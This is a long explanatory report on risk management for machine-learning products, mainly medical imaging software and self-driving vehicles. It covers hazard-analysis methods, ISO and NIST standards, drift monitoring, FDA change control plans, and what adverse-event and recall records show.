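Analysis and testing turn unknown situations into known ones. The maker can then reduce the danger of a known hazard by improving the product, or avoid the hazard by narrowing the domain in which the product is used. The aim is to leave as few unknown hazardous situations as possible.

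The Tempe crash is hard to classify under this scheme. The people who trained Uber's operators knew that jaywalking was a hazard, but perhaps nobody had recognized the hazard in the way the software kept discarding Herzberg's earlier positions. "Known" should therefore mean that the situation is in the risk management file and has an owner, not just that somebody in the company has seen it.

### Has the unknown area shrunk?

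Nobody can count situations that nobody has thought of, so a maker needs indirect evidence, most obviously a long record without harm. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every trip was complete, and its list of earlier incidents contains no collision with a pedestrian. By the rule of three, that record supports a claim of less than about one such collision in 187,000 miles. American drivers travel roughly 90 million miles for every road death. Pedestrian collisions and road deaths are slightly different measures, but the record was hundreds of times too short to show that the car was as safe as a human driver. Uber had also been changing the software, and operators sometimes took over, so the record supports an even weaker claim than the 187,000-mile figure suggests.

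A second kind of evidence is how often testers still meet something new. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all events seen.

Suppose testers of the X-ray software log 400 odd images and sort them by cause, and 24 of the causes appear only once. The chance that the next odd image has a new cause is about 24/400, or 6%. If the log grows to 1,600 images and 16 causes appear only once, the chance falls to about 1%. The maker can then fairly say that surprises have become rarer, provided the hospitals and patients stay the same. The estimate doesn't show how bad the next surprise will be. It also depends on how finely the testers sort, because a team that files everything under "poor image quality" will soon stop finding new causes.

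A maker can also have two teams search separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazardous situations both missed. If one team finds 30 situations, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, a standard estimate puts the total at 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The teams have found 36 different situations between them, which leaves about four. This estimate assumes that the teams miss situations independently. Like the programmers who wrote 27 versions of one program, they will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the number left is probably higher than four.

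All three methods work best for situations that occur fairly often. A maker can show that it is finding fewer new problems, but this does not prove that the rare and severe ones are gone, so it has to search for those specifically.

### What guidance asked of medical models

By the early 2020s, medical guidance recommended such a search. *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* (de Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2022) reviews 72 documents, selected from 2,683 screened, that give practical advice on building, testing or installing models that predict a patient's condition. It sorts the advice into six phases, from collecting data to everyday use.

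The advice on risk is in the fifth phase, when a hospital studies whether the finished software helps. Before the study starts, the team should identify sources of risk, extreme situations and possible failures, then set safety-critical levels and matching quality checks. During the study and afterwards, it should report errors, failures and near misses. A risk management plan can set out who does what, how staff log and report risks, and how the team deals with them.

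The list is sensible, but parts of it have little support. De Hond and colleagues cite three documents on identifying risks and extreme situations beforehand, but only one on safety-critical levels, a self-assessment checklist that an EU expert group published in 2020. They describe no method for finding an extreme situation or choosing a level. They also found that there was much less guidance on the later phases than on building and validating models, and that the division of accountability between developers, users and organisations needed more work.

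The timing is also a problem, because a team that first looks for extreme situations in the fifth phase has already collected its data and trained its model, and may be unable to start again. The review does recommend that teams consider safety in every phase, and the methods below are most useful when they do.

### Guide words

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed guide words in the 1960s to make people think about departures from normal operation. A team takes each flow in a plant, such as the acid in a pipe, and asks what would happen if there were none of it, more of it, or something other than it. The same words work on a model's inputs. For the images that reach the X-ray software:

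| Guide word | Situation | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | the network drops an image | the patient gets no flag, as if the lungs were normal | show "not analysed" |
| Late | images arrive in a batch after a network fault | the flag comes after the patient has got worse | alert staff when the delay passes ten minutes |
| More than | an overexposed image | the edge of the lung disappears | reject images outside the tested range of brightness |
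| Other than | another patient's image under this patient's name | the wrong patient moves up the queue | compare the patient's details in both systems |

Testers can easily miss the "no data" row in ordinary testing, because they need an image to measure accuracy. Guide words take little effort to use and lead a team to consider dull failures as well as dramatic ones. However, a team applies them to one input at a time, so they would be less likely to uncover a problem like Uber's, which came from how several parts of the system worked together.

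### Unsafe commands and missing feedback

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to those problems. Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the experiment with 27 versions of a program, developed it at MIT. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and managers, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst asks why that might happen, and often finds that a controller lacks some feedback.

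One command in the X-ray system leaves an image in its normal place in the queue, which is unsafe if the patient has a collapsed lung and nobody will open the image for hours. The software cannot detect the delay unless the queue reports how long each image has been waiting, and the maker cannot learn that the command was unsafe unless somebody passes on what the radiologist eventually found. The analysis therefore gives a reason for the plan's existing alert for unread images and its monthly count of confirmed cases.

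An analyst who had applied the method to Uber's car would have had to ask how the operator would know that the software was delaying braking. The operator had no indication of this until the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The method also applies to management. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, so they had little feedback on whether operators were watching the road. It is easier to draw the right diagram after a crash, though. An analyst in 2017 would have had hundreds of commands to consider, and the method doesn't rank them.

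### Failure analysis of the training process

Both methods start from the product in use, but some weaknesses enter much earlier, while engineers collect data or train the model. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, published in 2025 by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, adapts failure mode and effects analysis to these stages. The team comes mainly from Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries. They complain that ISO 21448 and related standards call for rigorous model training without prescribing a technique.

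Their template divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from use. For each step it lists ways the work could go wrong, their causes and the usual remedies, and the team adds ratings for severity, occurrence and detection. A row for the X-ray software might read:

- **Step:** collect data.
- **Failure:** the training set is incomplete.
- **Cause:** all the images came from the radiology department, where patients stand.
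- **Effect:** the software misses collapsed lungs in intensive care, where patients lie flat.
- **Remedy:** collect images from intensive care, or exclude it from the domain.

The template helps a team find a weakness before it spends money on training, and safety engineers already know the format. But several of the suggested remedies don't fit the failures they are listed beside. For poorly chosen input features, for example, the template suggests documenting how the team transformed the data, which would make the mistake easier to trace but wouldn't correct it. The template has no separate step for labelling, where Epic had its main problem, so a team would have to catch a bad definition of sepsis when it defines the task. It also keeps the multiplied score, which can rank a fatal failure too low. Schmitt and colleagues say that somebody still has to demonstrate the method's benefits on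 a real project.

### Stress tests

A stress test measures how a trained model performs on difficult cases, which an overall average can hide. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 collapsed lungs and the X-ray software finds 800 of them, the promised 80%. Now the team splits the cases by whether the image shows a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung:

| | Cases | Found | Share found |
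|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 600 | 560 | 93% |
| Without a chest drain | 400 | 240 | 60% |

The software has partly learned to recognise the treatment, much like a model that uses antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. It is therefore more likely to miss patients who have not been treated yet, and they need the flag most. The figures here are invented, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported the same pattern in a real model in 2020.

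A team can run this test only on groups it has thought of and can identify in the data. Its results are also imprecise for small groups. If the test set contains only five untreated patients lying flat and the software finds two of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The plan should then record that performance in this group is unknown, and the maker should either collect more cases or exclude the group.

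The team can also gradually blur, darken or crop good images and note where the software starts to fail. If it finds nearly as many cases in images 20% darker than normal as in the originals, but only half as many at 30%, the maker can have it reject images more than 20% darker. The team can easily make many such images, but a darkened image is not the same as one from a worn-out machine, so the maker should also check the limit on some images with real faults.

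### Misuse that a maker can foresee

ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, and the Tempe crash shows why it should. Uber banned operators from using their phones, but it caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, even though supervisors rarely checked. The NTSB cites research from several industries showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for rare failures, and get worse as the systems become more reliable. A company that gives one person this job for hours at a time should expect their attention to drift, whatever its rules are.

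For the X-ray software, the matching entry describes a tired radiologist on a night shift who reads the flagged images and leaves the rest for the day team. The manual may forbid this, but the software makes it tempting. The alert for unread images helps only if it also reaches someone else.

### A city without traffic lights

A plan that handles a single event well can still fail when many such events happen at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had planned for its driverless taxis there to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, and sometimes to ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and some cars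 waited in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once every five hours, which makes 100 requests an hour, and the remote staff can answer 300. In a power cut each car asks every half hour, so requests rise to 1,000 an hour and the backlog grows by 700 an hour. After ten minutes about 117 requests are waiting, and a car that asks then will wait about 23 minutes for an answer. The staffing would look generous if the requests were treated as independent, but a power cut affects every car at once.

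Waymo said it would update its cars with information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency plans. Applying the guide words to the cars' requests for help, as well as to the cameras and radar, might have revealed the problem earlier, because "more than" leads to the question of what happens if every car requests help at once. The maker of the X-ray software should ask the same question about the "not analysed" message. A radiologist can easily read one such image an hour, but a faulty update could send back all 300 of a day's images unread, so the hospital needs to decide beforehand who will read them.

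## General risk standards are adapted to machine learning, 2021 to 2026

Guide words, stress tests and similar methods help a maker find a trained model's weaknesses, but ISO 14971 gives no advice on where they belong in a risk management plan. Between 2021 and 2026, standards bodies wrote that advice for medical devices, industrial machinery and cars, and more general guidance for any organisation that uses AI.

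### The medical guidance

The medical work began with a 2020 white paper by the British standards body BSI and the US-based Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). According to the paper, machine-learning devices differ from rule-based ones in three ways: they learn from data, they can act with less supervision, and even well-trained clinicians may be unable to follow the reasons for their outputs. The paper called for guidance on applying ISO 14971 to such devices.

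The first result was AAMI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to artificial intelligence* (2022). According to AAMI (2023), it was the first guidance on AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognised. AAMI and BSI then jointly issued the same technical content as guide 34971, whose British edition is BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023). They had always intended it to become international guidance, according to BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023).

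ISO published the international version, ISO/TS 24971-2, on 17 June 2026, after national standards bodies had voted on two successive final drafts. It does not apply to devices that use large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or other generative AI. The first draft's abstract did not mention this exclusion, but the second draft's scope did. Pat Baird of Philips, who worked on both the American and the international documents, said in *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage* (Schmitt, 2024) that generative AI was not yet common when AAMI's committee wrote its guide, and that the committee was still debating whether to add it.

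Makers of excluded devices must still manage risk under ISO 14971, which covers every medical device, but they do so without the specification's guidance. The exclusion is also hard to apply. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) points out that large language models fit the specification's own definition of machine learning. If the maker of the X-ray software builds its next version on a large generative model but uses it only to produce a score between 0 and 1, the maker has to decide whether the specification applies and justify the decision in the risk management file.

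### What the guidance adds at each step

ISO's second final draft follows ISO 14971 clause by clause. The right-hand column below applies its additions to the X-ray software.

| Step | What the guidance adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the team | people who understand machine learning, data management, usability and clinical work | a data specialist checks who labelled the images |
| Writing the plan | monitoring, triggers for retraining, a way back to an earlier version | retrain if monthly misses pass the limit twice in a row |
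| Finding hazards | poor data, bias, overfitting, over-trust | a radiologist stops checking unflagged images |
| Estimating risk | a check that the data represent future patients | compare the ages of patients in the training set and the hospital |
| Choosing safeguards | data checks, human oversight, a planned handover to the user | "not analysed" appears when the software can't score an image |
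| Testing safeguards | the same patient record with a different age or sex | see below |
| Judging the total risk | silent failures and the product's level of autonomy | an update stops all flags without an error message |

Overfitting means a model has learned its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. Bias here means a systematic difference in how a product treats groups of people. Van Vroonhoven, whose working group wrote the specification, gave Schmitt an example: a model trained only on men may make wrong predictions for women.

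The draft suggests checking for bias by submitting a patient's record, then resubmitting it with a different age or sex. This suits a model that reads records, although a different answer isn't always a fault, because some diseases depend on age or sex. The test is much less useful for X-rays, because changing "male" to "female" in the image file doesn't change the chest in the image. The maker has to compare real images from men and women instead.

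Over-trust becomes more dangerous as a product does more on its own. According to NSF, the published specification has a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to a fully autonomous device that keeps learning. The X-ray software only reorders a queue, and a radiologist still reads every image. If a later version reported some images as normal without a radiologist, the same miss could go unnoticed for weeks.

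The draft also separates the model's acceptance criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk, and a product can meet one set and fail the other. In the earlier example, a quarter of the missed images waited for hours and one image in 10,000 led to an injury. If half of the missed images wait that long, the injury rate doubles to one in 5,000, which exceeds the plan's limit of one in 10,000 even though the model still meets its target of 80%.

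On deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the draft adds nothing to the general guidance on ISO 14971.

### Why the process stayed the same

All three documents leave the process in ISO 14971 unchanged. The process traces the chain from hazard to harm, which works the same way whether a programmer wrote the rules or a model learned them. In a remark quoted by AAMI, Baird said the process is the same but there are "new ways to fail". Keeping it is also practical, because regulators around the world already recognise ISO 14971 and companies have built their procedures on it. NSF calls this the right choice, since a manufacturer can add the new material without setting up a second system.

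However, the guidance stays general. NSF complains that the specification lists problems, such as how many test cases a maker needs, how reliable the labels are and how much drift should raise an alarm, but does not develop any of them. The specification also assumes a model with a limited set of outputs and a known right answer, which describes most medical models on the market. For these models, it is a good list of what to consider, but the maker still has to supply the numbers.

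### How functional safety sorts learned components

Machine learning was harder to fit into the standards for emergency stops and similar safety functions. Those standards grade software by how strictly people specified and checked it, and nobody specifies a trained model line by line. Some of them prohibit AI altogether. In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

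The report sorts AI components in two ways. The usage level depends on what the component does:

| Level | How the AI is used |
|---|---|
| A1 | in a safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | in a safety system, but without making such decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | only while engineers develop the safety system, with or without automatic decisions |
| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
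| D | outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it |

The technology class depends on how far existing methods can assure the component's safety. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they leave gaps that engineers can fill with additional methods. No known methods are adequate for Class III. Engineers can use ordinary safety methods for any class at level D, but the report offers no acceptable way to use a Class III component at the other levels.

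An annex gives the example of a mobile robot in a factory. A neural network, a kind of trained model, uses camera images to estimate how far away each object is. Ordinary software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view and stops the motor if something is too close. The network's usage level is A1 because it is part of a safety function and nobody confirms its estimates before the robot acts on them.

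To choose the class, engineers identify what existing standards already cover. The standards cover the program that builds the three-dimensional view, but not the distances that the network has learned to estimate. For these distances, the engineers list the properties they need, such as robustness to a dirty lens and good performance in a factory unlike the training sites, and look for ways to demonstrate each one. To verify performance, for example, they can decide beforehand what counts as enough testing, define a correct distance for each test image, measure the errors, and have someone independent review the results. The report concludes that suitable methods exist and puts the network in Class II.

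That conclusion provides limited assurance. The annex gives the detailed analysis for only one property at one stage, and Class II means that methods are available, not that the robot has passed the tests. The safety function still needs a target for how often it may fail.

### A disputed level

The usage level can be as debatable as the class. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applied the scheme to ships that refuel with hydrogen. The paper's system estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts where the gas will spread, with a range of uncertainty, so that operators can act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If the gas reaches that concentration, a conventional shutdown system stops the refuelling without using the forecast.

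Flehmig and colleagues assign the forecaster to level D because the shutdown is independent. But the technical report's own example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the purpose of the forecasts is to make shutdowns rarer. Some invented figures show why this matters. If gas would reach the limit ten times a year and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 times, the ship should expect

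10 × 0.001 = 0.01 failed shutdowns a year.

If good forecasts let operators prevent eight of the ten events, the figure falls to 0.002. If misleading forecasts lead them to keep refuelling through small leaks, and the limit is reached 15 times, the figure rises to 0.015. The shutdown works equally well in all three cases, but the highest risk is 7.5 times the lowest.

Level C seems the better choice. This forecaster would then have to stay fixed between releases, because the technical report allows a component to keep learning during use only at level D.

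ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its first part will contain requirements instead of general information, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The third part consists of examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, according to the notice for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Flehmig and colleagues still described the successor as under development that October.

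### Road vehicles

Car makers have their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers inadequate designs. ISO concluded that cars use AI in too many ways for one detailed set of requirements, so the document is mainly meant to help each project build an assurance argument, much like the safety case that NHS suppliers write. The initial hazard analysis is still covered by the two older standards.

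*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that estimates how full a car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the cabin. The paper's design adds a simple non-AI monitor that reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks dangerous estimates. Engineers can assess the monitor under ISO 26262 and use ISO/PAS 8800 for the model.

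A monitor like this is attractive because it puts the strictest requirements on the part that engineers understand best. But Skoglund and colleagues warn that it must be able to intervene for every kind of model failure. If the estimate sticks at a plausible value and the monitor doesn't react, part of the safety requirement falls on the model, and engineers have to test the model accordingly. Skoglund and colleagues recommend feeding the model deliberately corrupted sensor readings.

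The approach is harder to apply to language models. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the hazard of delayed steering in a vehicle that uses a language model, and finds that the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete. ISO has since begun to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a full series of standards, and registered the first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, on 7 October 2026.

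### Documents for the whole organisation

Three other documents apply to any organisation that develops or uses AI. ISO/IEC 23894, from February 2023, adapts the general guidelines of ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists the framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. Under these functions, an organisation assigns responsibility, works out where a system could do harm, tests the system, and acts on the results.

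A plan that followed each document would contain different entries:

| | Criteria | Roles | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | limits that follow from the organisation's objectives | risk owners, as in ISO 31000 | a system for collecting information on this and similar products after release |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | written criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and an assessment of effects on people and society | a designated manager who approves the remaining risks | a plan for telling users about incidents, and a way for staff to raise concerns |
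| NIST framework | the organisation's own tolerance for risk, in writing | documented responsibilities, with executives accountable for decisions | tracking, response and recovery, and information for the people affected |

The maker of the X-ray software could not get its limit of one injury per 10,000 images from any of the three, and none defines a near miss. The first two also use ISO 31000's broad definition of risk rather than ISO 14971's.

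Only ISO/IEC 42001 is written for certification. The certificate covers the supplier's management system, not the product, so a hospital can't treat it as evidence that a model performs well. A supplier could earn one with a model that misses half of all collapsed lungs, if it had assessed the risk and a manager had accepted it. The documents are more useful for matters that a single product's plan can't settle, such as who may stop a release when two departments disagree.

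### The European standard and harm to rights

The draft standard that CEN and CENELEC released for the AI Act in May 2026 deals with risks to individuals. They normally revise such a draft in response to comments and then hold a formal vote. A maker that follows the finished standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act, but only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

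The draft's hardest problem is harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. The Act assesses risk to these rights as it does risk of injury, by combining probability and severity. Supporters of scoring argue that a maker with fifty possible harms to rights needs a way to decide which to deal with first. Critics such as the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit find that product safety methods suit rights poorly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate, and a low risk score does not show that a limit meets any of these requirements.

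The X-ray software shows how the two approaches can conflict. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have a collapsed lung, and the current version finds 80% in each group. A new version finds 90% of the men's and 75% of the women's. If one missed case in 40 leads to an injury, as before, the results are:

| | Men injured | Women injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| New version | 2.5 | 6.25 | 8.75 |

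The new version is preferable if the plan counts only injuries. If the plan also protects equal treatment, the people applying it have to ask why women should bear a higher risk so that men can bear a lower one, and whether the maker could lower the risk for men without raising it for women. Giving unequal treatment a severity of, say, 3 out of 5 and adding it to the total would obscure these questions.

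Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, proposes a compromise in which assessors rate likelihood and severity for each right separately and never combine the results into one score. This seems sensible. Ratings can help a maker decide which risks to examine first, but the plan should also list conditions that apply regardless of the ratings, such as a ban on releasing a version that performs worse for any group than the version it replaces.

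### Watching for drift

Such a condition is useful only if somebody keeps measuring. Drift is distribution shift that develops while a product is in use, as patients, machines and working habits change. Under ISO's medical draft, if safety depends on performance, the plan must describe how the maker will monitor performance and with which data. The plan should also specify what would trigger retraining. The draft gives no thresholds, so the maker has to work out what its chosen limit can detect.

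The X-ray plan requires an investigation if the software misses more than 50 collapsed lungs in a month. At the expected detection rate of 80%, it will miss about 36 of 180 confirmed cases a month. If the rate drops to 70%, it will miss about 54 a month, and the count will exceed 50 in about seven months out of ten. If the rate drops only to 75%, it will miss about 45 a month, and the count will exceed 50 in about one month in six.

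Counting over three months makes a drop in the detection rate easier to notice. The expected total is then 108, and a limit of 130 gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time. At a detection rate of 75%, the total would pass that limit about two times in three. But the maker waits longer to find out, and in the meantime the software misses nine more patients a month than it should. A plan can use both a monthly limit for sudden failures and a quarterly limit for slow decline.

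Confirmed diagnoses arrive late, so the maker should also monitor the software's output. At a threshold of 0.5, the software flags 6.5% of images, or about 20 of the 300 a day at the hospital in the earlier example. If a new X-ray machine raised that to 40, staff could notice the same day. But a rise could mean more false alarms or more sick patients, and the number of flags can stay the same while the model misses different patients. A rise is therefore a reason to check some images, but is not enough reason on its own to retrain the model.

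According to NSF, the specification distinguishes three responses to a fall in performance: improving the product's underlying concept, retraining the model, and letting the model learn continuously from new patients. Continuous learning is the hardest to control because the model keeps changing after it has passed its tests.

The plan may also need to include a way to return to an earlier version of the system. ISO's draft advises makers to rehearse the return and to check that the old version introduces no new risks. For example, if a hospital has bought a new kind of X-ray machine since the last update, the old version may never have been tested on its images.

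### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators normally approve a particular version of a device, and a significant change requires a new application. That discourages makers from correcting a model that has begun to drift. The FDA proposed a solution in 2019, Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Under a predetermined change control plan, a maker gets approval for certain future changes along with the device. It works as follows:

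1. The maker describes each planned change. For the X-ray software, this might be retraining the model to read images from a second manufacturer's machines.
2. It writes a protocol that covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
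4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When the time comes, the maker retrains the model and runs the tests. If the new version fails, the maker keeps the old one and records the failure.
6. If it passes, the maker documents the change, releases the version without a new application, tells users what is different and monitors the results.

The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. For example, software approved to find collapsed lungs can't be changed this way to diagnose pneumonia. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider determined in advance and the original assessment covered do not count as a substantial modification.

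The protocol should fix the number of test cases as well as the percentage for the pass marks in the second step. Suppose the new version must find at least 80% of collapsed lungs on the second manufacturer's machines. If it finds 40 of 50 test cases, the true rate could be from about 67% to 89%. If it finds 320 of 400, the uncertainty shrinks to about four percentage points either way.

It should also limit how often the maker may use the same test set. Suppose a retrained version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tries 20 such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

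1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The maker could follow every other step correctly and still release a version that performs worse than it did in testing. To prevent this, the protocol can require fresh cases for the final test and a record of every version that failed.

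## What adverse-event records of AI products show, and how events are reviewed, 2018 to 2026

Even a maker that tests every new version on fresh cases will learn of some failures only from reports by the hospitals, patients and drivers who encounter them. Many of these reports are public in the United States. Few devices built on machine learning were on the market before 2018, but researchers have since collected enough reports to study how these products fail in use.

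Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, along with malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The rules therefore cover some near misses. Hospitals must also report certain events, and anyone else may do so. For many years the FDA published these reports in a database called MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and it scheduled the device reports to move there in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch does not change what companies have to report, so the reports will be easier to search but won't contain more information.

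### What the device reports contain

The first large analysis covered 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses, according to *From model failure to system harm*. A single mammography product accounted for 184 of the reports. Most reports (82%) concerned the data going into the model, as when a scan stopped halfway and the patient needed another dose of X-rays. Only 25 concerned errors in the algorithm's own processing.

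Mistakes in using a device made up 18 of the reports, but 10 of those 18 involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about faults in the device. Differences in reporting alone could produce much of this gap, because a hospital will report a broken scanner even if nobody is hurt, while few people report their own harmless mistakes. Mistakes in use may also be more dangerous than faults.

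Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are unusually bad, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting. A low count doesn't show that a product is safe either, as a system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

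The labels can also be misleading. Two of the 943 reports were filed as deaths, and both involved users of the glucose meter. One patient's family said the death was unrelated to the device. The other patient had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the meter contributed to the death.

Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) found that, of 429 reports about AI devices, 108 were potentially related to the AI and 148 contained too little information to tell. Even if all 108 were AI failures, the true share of reports involving AI failures could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

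### Why the form hides model errors

The reporting system developed around products such as stents and hip implants. A surgeon who removes a cracked implant can see the fault in a single patient, but a model's faults often appear only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The prediction may still be sound, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are clearly too high, but a form about one patient has no place to record that.

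The X-ray software has the same problem. If its detection rate fell from 80% to 70%, the 18 extra misses a month at the hospital in the earlier example would look like the 36 expected ones, and the maker could argue that each was within the promised performance. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it, which creates no event to report.

Investigators have codes for faults in AI training. The coding guide from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) gives a worked example. Software that checks chest X-rays fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who later needs intensive care. The investigator finds that the training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses, codes the device problem as a false negative, and codes the cause as a fault in the AI's training and validation. Neither AI code was new in IMDRF's 2026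 release, so a lack of suitable codes was not the main obstacle.

Getting the information that justifies the code is harder. In the example, the investigators needed the device's logs and data from the hospital. They also found that the problem first appeared in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions, but the codes assigned to the case don't include this. The omission is serious for products that change often. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received software updates. A researcher who combines reports on several versions may average a good version with a bad one.

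### Why a report does not prove cause

A Reuters investigation of AI in surgery, published in February 2026, found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices that use AI, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). According to one report, software misidentified fetal body parts in prenatal ultrasound scans, but no patient was harmed. The FDA cautioned that such reports often lack detail and are not enough on their own to establish blame.

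The most striking case was TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News' reprint of the Reuters article, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in TruDi's first three years or so on the market. Since its maker, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. A lawsuit alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy.

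If the second period lasted about four years, reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. That justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that the AI caused the increase. If surgeons used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would not have changed. Publicity may also have prompted people to report events they would once have ignored. To separate these explanations, an investigator would need the number of operations with each version and recordings of the operations that went wrong, showing whether the AI feature was on, but the reports contain neither.

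### What recalls add

Recalls are better evidence of a fault, because the manufacturer has decided that something needs correcting. In American usage, a recall can be a repair or software correction as well as a withdrawal.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. Of all the recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for comparable devices in general.

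That 43% is hard to interpret by itself because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. The survival estimates in the same study adjust for this. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two, and less than 1% a year in the two after that. Even after this adjustment, the risk seems to be highest soon after release, so a plan should provide for the closest monitoring then.

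Recalls were also more common among devices without reported clinical testing. Their odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled:

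| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% |

Companies that test their products may also design them more carefully, so neither study shows that testing prevents recalls. Recalls also don't always concern the AI. Ren and colleagues found that 12% of products combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2% of software-only products.

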